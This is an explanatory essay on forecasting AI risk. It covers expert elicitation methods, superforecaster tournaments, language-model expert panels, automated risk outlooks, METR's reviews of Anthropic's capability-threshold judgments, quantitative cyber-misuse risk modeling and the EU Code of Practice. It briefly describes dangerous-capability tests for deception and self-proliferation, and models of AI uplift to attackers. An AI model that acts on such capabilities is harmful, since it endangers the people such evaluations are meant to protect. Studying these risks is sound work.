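If two experts expect test scores of 40 and 60, each with a standard deviation of 10 points, their own uncertainty and their disagreement each contribute a variance of 100. The pooled standard deviation is the square root of 200, or about 14. Averaging the ends of their ranges would give a standard deviation of only 10, because it leaves out the disagreement. In LEAP's surveys, Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts and the experts' own uncertainty each made up about half of the total variation.

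Confidence intervals around a median cause a related confusion because they shrink as more people take part, even if those people disagree by factors of a million. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the upper ends of the 95% intervals for total extinction risk were only two to five times the lower ends. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement found this surprisingly narrow, and another explained that the intervals concern what the median member of each group would say.

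With fewer than about ten experts, printing every estimate is simplest. For a larger panel, a report could give the median, the range of the middle half of the answers, the highest and lowest answers, and the number of experts. If the panel splits into camps, the report should give each camp its own line. It should also name the pooling rule and state whether the experts had talked to each other.

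### Delphi and IDEA

Structured protocols are meant to let experts learn from one another without letting the most senior or talkative person decide the result. In the Delphi method, developed in the 1950s by researchers at RAND, an American think tank, experts read the same briefing and privately give estimates with written reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary, including the arguments for unusually high and low answers, and the experts revise their estimates. They repeat this until the answers settle or they have completed the planned rounds. Lorenz and Fritz cite an estimate of three to four months for a typical three-round study. A 1990 assessment of five American nuclear plants involved several hundred experts and took several years.

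The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) relies more on discussion. Experts first investigate the question alone and give a private estimate, using the four-step interval for quantities. They then see one another's anonymous answers and discuss them with a facilitator, who asks for evidence on both sides and checks that everyone understands the question the same way. Without having to reach agreement, each expert then privately makes a second estimate, and the organiser pools these, usually with equal weights. The discussion is probably worth the extra time for AI questions, where two experts may mean different things by "catastrophe", and a team could run the whole protocol in one afternoon.

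Neither method can fix a question that combines very different outcomes. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks in a three-round Delphi study, which defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy. The University of Queensland (2026) reports that, if nobody acts to reduce the risks, the experts consider 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years. With practical safeguards, the number falls to five. A very expensive cyberattack would count as a catastrophe under this definition, so these figures aren't comparable with estimates for events that kill a tenth of humanity.

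### A tournament that changed few minds

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether months of argument could bring the forecasts of superforecasters and experts closer together. Its 169 participants, split roughly evenly between the two groups, first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams within their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally read the reasoning of another mixed team. Because nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, the organisers offered bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting what other participants would say.

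The experts and superforecasters ended far apart, and the gap in percentage points was widest for AI. According to a summary by Rose Hadshar and the Institute, the median expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 2%. For a catastrophe from any cause, the medians were 20% and 9%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) concludes that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

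Several participants blamed the format in comments on the announcement. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies in the written debate threads and forgetting the details by the time they came. The same participant had spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast. Teams had about a dozen members, mostly with anonymous usernames, and participants suggested groups of three to five and video calls instead. About half the experts (51%) dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, which left fewer people to defend the experts' case. One participant also suspected that strong team identities made people stubborn. These complaints are believable but unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same disagreement persisted in a later project by the Institute, in which worried and sceptical forecasters each spent between 25 and 100 hours on it.

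Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when embarrassing feedback is far off. Consistent with this, the forecasters most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were. The most and least concerned participants also agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators, so few upcoming events could prove either side wrong. This seems to me the most useful clue, because people who make the same forecasts for the next five years can learn little from each other about that period.

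Differences in general outlook probably also contributed to the gap. People who gave high estimates for AI risk tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases too, which suggests that they differed over more than arguments about AI. Recruitment also matters, since 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. This explains the initial gap better than it explains why the gap persisted.

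Forecasters who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower risks. This is only weak evidence for the sceptics, because someone close to the majority view can predict others' answers from their own. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups performed equally well overall on near-term questions, so past accuracy doesn't settle which group to trust either. Averaging their median probabilities of AI catastrophe would give 7%, which represents neither group's view, so a developer that consults both groups should report both medians.

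### AI models as panelists

Panels of human experts are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to replace them with language models. In Lorenz and Fritz's version, five copies of a model play different roles, such as malware analyst and compliance officer. Each makes an estimate and explains it. Another copy summarises the arguments, and the five panelists then revise their estimates.

To test whether such estimates are reliable, Lorenz and Fritz used three cybersecurity benchmarks with known results. They hid one AI agent's success rate and asked a panel to estimate it from the other agents' rates, in a single round without feedback. The panels running on the two strongest models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while predicting the average of the other agents' rates gave errors of 12 to 20 points. Most of the panels' skill came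 from knowing which agent they were judging. On two of the benchmarks, the correlation between the estimated and true success rates was negative when the researchers withheld all names and above 0.9 when they restored them.

The models also did fairly well compared with people. In a 2025 study, two panels of cybersecurity experts estimated how likely an attacker with AI help would be to develop working malware, and their answers differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1's panel differed from one of them by only 5 points, so the model's answers were reasonable by human standards. However, that is a weak standard because the two human panels disagreed so much.

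The stated ranges were less reliable, containing the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The roles added little variety. In the first round of another cyber risk study, estimates differed by 2.4 points between roles on the same model and by 4.8 points between models given the same role. After feedback, the difference between roles fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. Five copies of one model therefore count as far fewer than five experts. A team using such a panel should run several models from different developers and report the first-round spread, because the final spread understates the panel's uncertainty.

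The method's clearest advantage is that it is easy to repeat, whereas a human panel might take weeks to reconvene. For one question about ransom payments, the briefing gave a payment rate of 30% and an average payment of $550,000 among victims who paid. Most of the panelists multiplied the two and started from $165,000, although the question concerned only victims who paid. The mistake was visible in their written reasoning, and after the researchers clarified the question, the GPT-5.1 panel's estimate came within 6% of the human median.

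The two model panels did worst far from known data. For sea-level rise by 2050 in a high-warming scenario, their medians were about half the human median. For 2300, their medians differed from each other by a factor of 2.6.

### How good AI forecasters have become

On ordinary questions, the best AI systems now perform about as well as the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, mixes questions about data series such as share prices with "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and that one from the company Cassi AI beat the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions.

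The Institute cautions that it last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024 and uses a statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated, whereas they normally work in teams. It also suspects that AI systems copy market prices, since the forecasts of an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026) checked 527 ForecastBench entrants and found that none clearly beat the market price after a correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median didn't either, so copying can't be the only reason the scores are close.

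A contest with fresh human forecasts supports the same conclusion. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. Adding weak forecasters made the pool worse, which is an argument for weighting forecasters or at least requiring a minimum standard.

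It is less clear whether the skill carries over to the questions that matter for AI safety. One problem is that errors in small probabilities are hard to detect. Suppose a model gave a 0.01% chance to each of 1,000 independent events whose true chance was 0.1%. There would be a 37% chance that none of them happened, in which case nobody would notice the error. A benchmark of ordinary questions therefore provides very little evidence about whether a model can distinguish 0.01% from 0.1%.

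Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI models also did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Institute tested them about a year earlier. Specialists Alexander consulted think models are improving but still trail top superforecasters. Even a correct conditional forecast may not answer a causal question. For example, catastrophe may be more likely in worlds where a government pauses AI development simply because governments pause when they see danger. The Institute is studying this problem with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

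Forecasts about AI itself have a poor record as well. Alexander gives an example of underestimated progress from the summer of 2026, when top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. One such case proves little, but Alexander describes forecasts that underestimated the pace of progress year after year.

### Automated risk estimates beside those of LEAP

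The Forecasting Research Institute has nevertheless begun to publish catastrophe forecasts from AI models, updated weekly. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) in September. AIRO uses the four eligible models that score highest on an index of general capability, with at most one from each model family. According to the Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale. The headline figure is the unweighted median. The launch models were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Because they come from only two developers, they may share many of their errors.

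LEAP's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked human experts a similar question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their answers for slow and rapid AI progress. Both projects define a catastrophe as the death of about a tenth of the world's population.

| Median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
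| AIRO, four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| LEAP experts, no scenario given | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The AI models' estimate for 2050 is three times the experts' and slightly above even the experts' estimate for rapid progress. The models may expect faster progress, or they may assign more risk to the same progress. They also answered three months after the experts. But the comparison depends on the choice of models. Opus 5 gave only 1.5% for 2050, so a dashboard that used it alone would have shown a lower estimate from AI than from the experts. GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. Since the median was 6%, the other two models must have been between 4.5% and 7.5%, which makes Opus 5 the only outlier.

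AIRO's models also forecast how risk depends on capability. When each model assumed that the capability index would reach the 75th percentile of that model's forecast six months later, the pooled estimate for a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%. The LEAP experts' estimate for 2030 is more than 12 times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress, but those scenarios are much further apart than two nearby index scores.

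LEAP's experts consider smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The public's median was 35%. If such an event happens, the experts gave a one in four chance that it comes by 2031, which implies an overall chance of about 16% by that year. They expected reported cybercrime losses in the United States to reach $70 billion in 2031 under rapid AI progress and $46 billion under slow progress. Under rapid progress, they gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040.

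A developer would do better to report AIRO's 6% and LEAP's 2% separately than to average them to 4%. AIRO's models search the web before they answer and may well read LEAP's published results, so the average could count the same experts twice.

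## How evaluation teams estimate capability thresholds and risk

AIRO's models and LEAP's experts forecast harm from AI in general. A developer about to release a particular model has to judge whether that model has crossed a capability threshold, how soon a later one will, and how much harm might follow. Test results help answer these questions but rarely settle them. If a model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks, someone still has to judge how closely the tasks resemble real attacks and whether better prompting would have raised the score.

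### Commissioning forecasts from outside

In March 2024, Google DeepMind published an early set of tests for dangerous capabilities, which it had run on its Gemini 1.0 models. The tests covered persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (a model's ability to spread and keep itself running without human help) and a model's ability to reason about itself. The evaluators found no strong dangerous capabilities but saw early warning signs. They also commissioned outside professional forecasters to predict when models would pass the tests.

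Those models are long obsolete, but the idea is still good because a test result describes a model that already exists, and a developer that waits until a model passes may have no time left to build safeguards. The tests also gave the forecasters definite tasks to consider, and outsiders have less reason than the developer's own staff to hope for a particular answer. However, they were forecasting test results rather than harm, so even perfect forecasts would be misleading if the tests measured the wrong thing.

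### Asking staff whether a model could replace a colleague

In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research and development (R&D). Models had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous work, scoring too close to the maximum for the results to be very informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the survey in detail.

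The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools and software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted the five people who did not choose it to clarify what they meant.

| Stage | Chance below 50% | Any other answer, or none |
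|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 5 |
| After Anthropic contacted the five | 15 | 1 |

Anthropic explained that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Its risk report then stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted that person as a "no" because they were "clearly answering something different". In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) called this a miscount and a significant problem. METR expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

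Contacting only the people with worrying answers is a problem even if nobody pressures them. Suppose four people misread the question, and two ticked a high answer by mistake while the other two ticked "unlikely". Following up only on the high answers corrects just the first two mistakes, so the result shifts towards safety whatever the staff believe. METR rated this a minor issue. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

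METR objected more strongly to the answer options. The table would look the same whether all fifteen people thought the chance was 40% or 1%. A developer with a 40% chance of crossing a threshold in three months should already be preparing safeguards. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%" or letting people enter any percentage. The answer options seem a more serious flaw than the small sample, since asking 160 people the same question would still not separate 40% from 1%.

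The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title named the stricter safety level that the survey was meant to rule in or out, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR recommended more neutral language. It also objected to the threshold itself, because AI could make research progress dangerously fast without replacing anyone, for example if models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction.

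People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an Anthropic system card (the report that a developer publishes on a model's tests), heavy users estimated their own productivity gain at a median of 2 times and a mean of more than 3. A critic quoted in *wunan's shortform* suspected that these figures were inflated, and a comment in the same thread cites a trial by METR. In that trial, published in July 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but there is little reason to think that people now judge their own speed any better.

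METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating R&D was very low. It relied mainly on evidence from outside the survey, namely its own evaluations of the model and months of public use without a credible report of the model automating any dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

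Such surveys could be much more useful with little extra work. Anthropic could ask for percentages, follow up with a random selection of respondents instead of only the worried ones, and publish the answers from before and after the follow-up. Unlike most AI forecasts, answers to a three-month question can be checked soon. If the company defined in advance what would count as a replacement, each survey would add to a record of how well its staff's probabilities match what happens.

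### From a benchmark score to an amount of damage

Anthropic's survey produced a judgment about capability, which is not enough to judge harm. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that capability scores are inputs to a risk estimate, not substitutes for one. A dangerous capability does little damage if few people want to misuse it or if defences stop those who try.

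SaferAI, whose expert panels and simulated experts came up earlier, published a method in December 2025 for covering the remaining distance. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide it into six steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios that represents the risk, by combining types of attacker, target and method.
2. Break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. The chance of success depends on a sequence of smaller steps, each with its own probability.
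3. Estimate these factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose an indicator of AI ability, such as performance on a benchmark.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had a model that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Use simulation to carry the experts' ranges through to a range for the total damage.

Experts supply most of the judgment at the fifth step, where they follow the IDEA protocol and give a best guess and a range for each factor. Tying the question to a benchmark means the answers can be reused for later models. When a new model solves harder tasks, the team looks up the estimates for that difficulty instead of reconvening the panel, if the benchmark still measures what attackers need.

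Invented figures for a single scenario show how the factors combine:

| Factor | Little or no AI | With a model that solves the harder tasks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 130 | 1.3 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 | 1.25 |
| Damage per year | $10 million | $39 million | 3.9 |

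None of the four increases looks alarming, but together they almost quadruple the damage. A team that tested only whether AI makes attacks more likely to succeed would have found a ratio of 1.6.

In the simulation, a computer draws a value for each factor from the expert's distribution, multiplies the four values, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose each distribution is lognormal, with a 90% range from half the expert's best guess to twice it. If her errors on the four factors are independent, they partly cancel, and the 90% range for the total runs from about $10 million (a quarter of $39 million) to $156 million (four times $39 million).

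The errors may not be independent. If the model is much easier to misuse than she thought, all four factors could be higher at once. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the range would run from a sixteenth to sixteen times the central figure, or $2.4 million to $624 million. The average of the simulated totals would also rise, from $56 million to $161 million, because the very bad cases would become worse and more common. Whoever sets up the simulation can therefore almost triple the expected damage without changing any expert's answers. Touzet and colleagues complain that published estimates tend to overlook such dependencies. A careful report would give the result with and without the dependencies.

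SaferAI runs the simulation separately for each expert and then mixes the results, which preserves the disagreement between experts. The output can support a claim such as "if a model scores above this level, we are 90% confident that annual damage will exceed $1 billion". A regulator could compare that with a limit, as aviation authorities do when they require catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues also point out that later data can show such a claim to be wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures hardly change, its makers know they need to revise it, but they could defend a prediction of "significantly" more damage after almost any outcome.

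### What the cyber study found

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They used two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which is based on security flaws that companies have paid people to find. Nine security experts gave estimates for one of the attack scenarios, discussed their differences with a facilitator, and estimated again. The researchers also had language models play the part of experts to produce estimates for all nine scenarios, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

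The human experts varied greatly in how confident they were about assessing their own uncertainty. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. This is partly because probabilities can't differ by more than 100 percentage points, while one person's estimate of the number of attackers can easily be twenty times another's. Disagreement also grew with the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, which makes planning ahead harder because the hardest tasks represent the capabilities of models that developers have yet to build.

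The structure of the questions makes some incoherent answers easy to catch. If an expert gives attackers a 30% chance of success with a model that solves tasks of medium difficulty, and 25% with a model that also solves hard ones, she is implying that the extra ability hurts the attacker. She may have a reason, perhaps that defenders would gain more from the better model, but more likely she estimated the two cases separately and didn't compare them. A facilitator should raise this with her before the numbers go into a simulation, because the inconsistency won't be visible in the final total.

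The AI estimators gave probabilities close to the humans' but lower figures for quantities, so they predicted less total risk. The gap widened as the tasks became harder. They also expressed less uncertainty than the humans, especially about highly capable models. This fits Lorenz and Fritz's finding that simulated experts' ranges often miss the true value. Eight of the nine scenarios had no human panel, so their totals may well be lower, and their ranges narrower, than a panel would have given. The humans were not necessarily right, because both groups had very little data on the damage that AI-assisted attacks have caused.

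In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems at the time already increased the expected damage in the risk models. A system that could reliably solve every benchmark task would increase it considerably further. No single factor explained most of the rise, and neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions at this stage. Comparisons between scenarios are probably safer to use than the dollar amounts, because an expert who exaggerates everything by the same factor will still rank the scenarios correctly.

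Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) propose replacing precise probabilities with broad bands that span orders of magnitude. These are easier for experts who can't tell 1% from 3%, but a band that wide can hide a real fivefold increase. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, finds no agreement on what the state of the art is. Methods from the nuclear industry rely on engineers listing the ways a system might fail before it does. Nobody can yet do that for a general-purpose AI model, so even a careful simulation covers only the scenarios that someone thought to include.

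### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

Anthropic's staff survey had only weakly addressed how far AI is taking over AI research, and METR later examined the question much more closely. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time evaluators. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

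METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. Much of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that merges many benchmarks into one scale.

| Basis for the estimate | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times | 1.3 to 3 would not surprise it |
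| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
| AECI, other reasonable choices of analysis | not given | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | not given |

These ranges measure different things. The 95% interval covers statistical noise under one set of analytic choices. Other choices can lower the estimate to 1.1, well below that interval, so a reader who saw only the interval would be too confident that progress has sped up substantially. The range from 1.3 to 3 reflects METR's judgment of all the evidence, but METR attached no probability to it, so nobody could later check whether it was well calibrated. "Would not be surprised" might mean a 10% chance of a value that extreme, or a 30% chance.

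METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may be due to Anthropic's earlier scores being too low, or to its models being less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers. The choice of models also matters because, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at released models could still argue for one sudden jump followed by normal progress. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend, but outsiders can't test them.

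METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. If that means 80% of the extra speed, progress without AI's help would be running at about 1.2 times the old rate. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own.

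### What redaction does to an estimate

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check it. Anthropic's reason was that the information could accelerate other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. The missing material includes estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks.

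"About twice as fast" is therefore best treated as the opinion of a well-informed expert. The published numbers alone are consistent with almost anything from a slight speed-up to a near tripling. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the private case is stronger than the public one. That may be so, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Access to that evidence probably makes METR's estimate better than an outsider's, but the estimate is still uncertain.

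METR worked from data that Anthropic collected and chose to share, so the two do not count as independent sources. METR disclosed that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities midway through the work, and that one METR team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the same period. Another colleague reviewed that person's work.

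Anthropic had asked for similar trust earlier in the year. When its Claude Mythos Preview model made an unusually large jump in ability, the company interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes its admission that this was its most direct evidence and also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly". A developer's best evidence about its own acceleration is likely to be commercially valuable, so developers will keep asking the public to trust evidence they don't publish. An outside evaluator with full access can partly solve this problem, especially if it records a probability for its conclusion that people can check once the evidence is no longer commercially sensitive.

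Outsiders can also test a redacted conclusion against other evidence, though this is harder than it looks. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, asks how much faster researchers must be working if overall progress has doubled. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside computing power, so she estimates that they must be improving 2 to 3 times as fast as before. Finding them takes both labour and experiments. Let *m* be the speed-up in finding better algorithms and *λ* the weight of labour in that work. If computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, the required speed-up in labour is:

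*m*^(1/*λ*)

Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so *λ* is 0.5 and labour must be 4 to 9 times as productive. She raises this to about 10 because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Her estimate is close to the roughly 12-fold gain that Anthropic staff informally report.

The agreement is less impressive than it seems. The formula gives 2.7 to 4.8 with *λ* at 0.7 and 10 to 39 with *λ* at 0.3, so a small change in *λ* could have made it match almost any figure the staff reported. The staff figure is also a self-report of the kind METR criticised in the spring. Cotra does call her estimate very uncertain.

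### A threshold met by expectation

These figures mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, the threshold is met when the company observes *or expects* progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and when AI's automation of that research is a plausible cause.

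Anthropic's public risk report of August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered an overall speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

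With this much uncertainty, arguing about whether 1.97 is below 2 makes little sense. If we treat METR's later interval for the index as a rough credible interval and fit a lognormal curve to its upper half, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. A yes-or-no statement hides that chance, so a developer could instead report its probability that the true figure is above the threshold and say in advance what probability would make it act.

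In early November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Cotra had argued four days earlier that METR's findings already showed that the threshold had been crossed, but relying on expectations let Anthropic act without settling that question.

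Acting on expectation is sensible, because a threshold that requires observed acceleration can be met only after the acceleration has begun. But this makes the threshold depend on a forecast, and "expect" is ambiguous. Suppose a developer sees a 60% chance that progress next year will run at 1.6 times the old rate and a 40% chance that it will run at 3 times. The average is 2.16, so the developer expects more than a doubling in the statistical sense, but it also thinks a doubling probably won't happen. The policy would need to specify whether the threshold depends on the average or on whether a doubling is likely.

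A better rule would weigh the harm of preparing too late against the harm of preparing too early. If the first would be nine times the second, the developer should act once the probability of a doubling passes 10%, long before it "expects" one in either sense. The figure of nine is a contestable judgment, but stating it would let outsiders see what they are disagreeing about.

The forecast also needs a measure and a date. A version that people could check might read: "We give a 70% chance that our capability index will rise at least twice as fast between November 2026 and October 2027 as it did in its fastest year before AI contributed much." The company would have to name that baseline year in advance, because an unusually slow baseline makes any later progress look like acceleration. If the company slowed down in response to its forecast, the doubling might never happen. It should specify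 how to score that case so that a warning that worked isn't counted as a false alarm.

### What the EU Code asks

The EU's Code of Practice, in its text of 10 July 2025, makes this kind of forecasting an ongoing duty for providers who sign its safety and security chapter. They commit to defining tiers of systemic risk, based at least on model capabilities, including one that the model has not reached. In their safety frameworks, they must also estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached.

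The Code explicitly accepts time ranges and probability distributions. Providers may also consider aggregate forecasts, surveys and other estimates that they produce with other providers, and they must justify their estimates, including the underlying assumptions and uncertainties. The Code does not require them to attach a probability to a range, so a provider could write "between 2027 and 2030" without saying whether it meant a 50% range or a 95% one. The template framework that METR (2025) published for the Code has a section headed "Estimated timelines to higher tiers", where a provider could give a fuller estimate, such as a 10% chance that a model exceeds the tier by June 2027, a 50% chance by the end of 2028, and a 15% chance that none does before 2035.

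The rest of the chapter also leaves the choice of method open. Its provisions on estimating risk allow anything from a qualitative score to a probability distribution. They call for state-of-the-art methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code never defines them. Some freedom is reasonable while nobody knows which method works best, but two providers could comply fully and still produce estimates that no one can compare.

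Digital Watch reports that the European Commission is considering the use of aggregate forecasts from across the industry. The group would be small, since the chapter's drafters assumed in their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that its obligations would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. A regulator also needs to know when the *first* provider will reach a new tier, and an average of the providers' timelines would not show this. If each of ten providers has a 10% chance of reaching the tier within a year, the chance that at least one does is 65% if their progress is independent, but only 10% if they all succeed or fail together. The actual chance is somewhere in between because most of them use similar methods and chips, so the Commission would need to ask directly when the first provider will reach the tier.

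## Checking AI forecasts against what happened

A regulator that asks providers when they will reach a new risk tier needs to know how much to trust their answers, and the best guide is how earlier forecasts turned out. Most of the AI capability forecasts that researchers have checked predicted slower progress than occurred, while forecasts of how those capabilities would affect the world have been wrong in both directions.

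### How to audit a set of forecasts

To audit forecasts later, someone has to save each one on the day it is made, with its date, the exact wording of the question, the background figures, and the forecaster's whole range instead of only the best guess. The auditor should also decide in advance which forecasts to include, because that choice can determine the result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve of the most prominent public predictions about AI. By August 2026, four of the five with a verdict were misses, including predictions that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The only hit was a prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This list may exaggerate how much people overestimate AI, because predictions often get attention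 for being extreme.

Long deadlines create another bias. A prediction that something will happen by 2030 can come true in 2026, but it can't fail before 2030. Suppose a forecaster gives ten events a 50% chance each of happening by 2030, and two of them happen by 2026. An auditor who then counts only the settled questions will find that every 50% forecast came true. The simplest remedy is to include only questions whose deadline has passed.

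The auditor then resolves each question under its original criteria, which may take some judgment. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* audits a survey in which 421 people forecast events in 2025. One question was whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but the company removed persuasion from its framework in April, so the question had no answer. On RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, the score used to resolve the question covered only five of the seven tasks. Epoch also changed the outcome for a third question from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication. Such decisions are defensible, but an auditor should publish them because together they could bias the result.

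For yes-or-no questions, the auditor can now draw a calibration curve. For quantities, the auditor learns more by recording where each outcome fell in the forecaster's distribution, such as at the 95th percentile.

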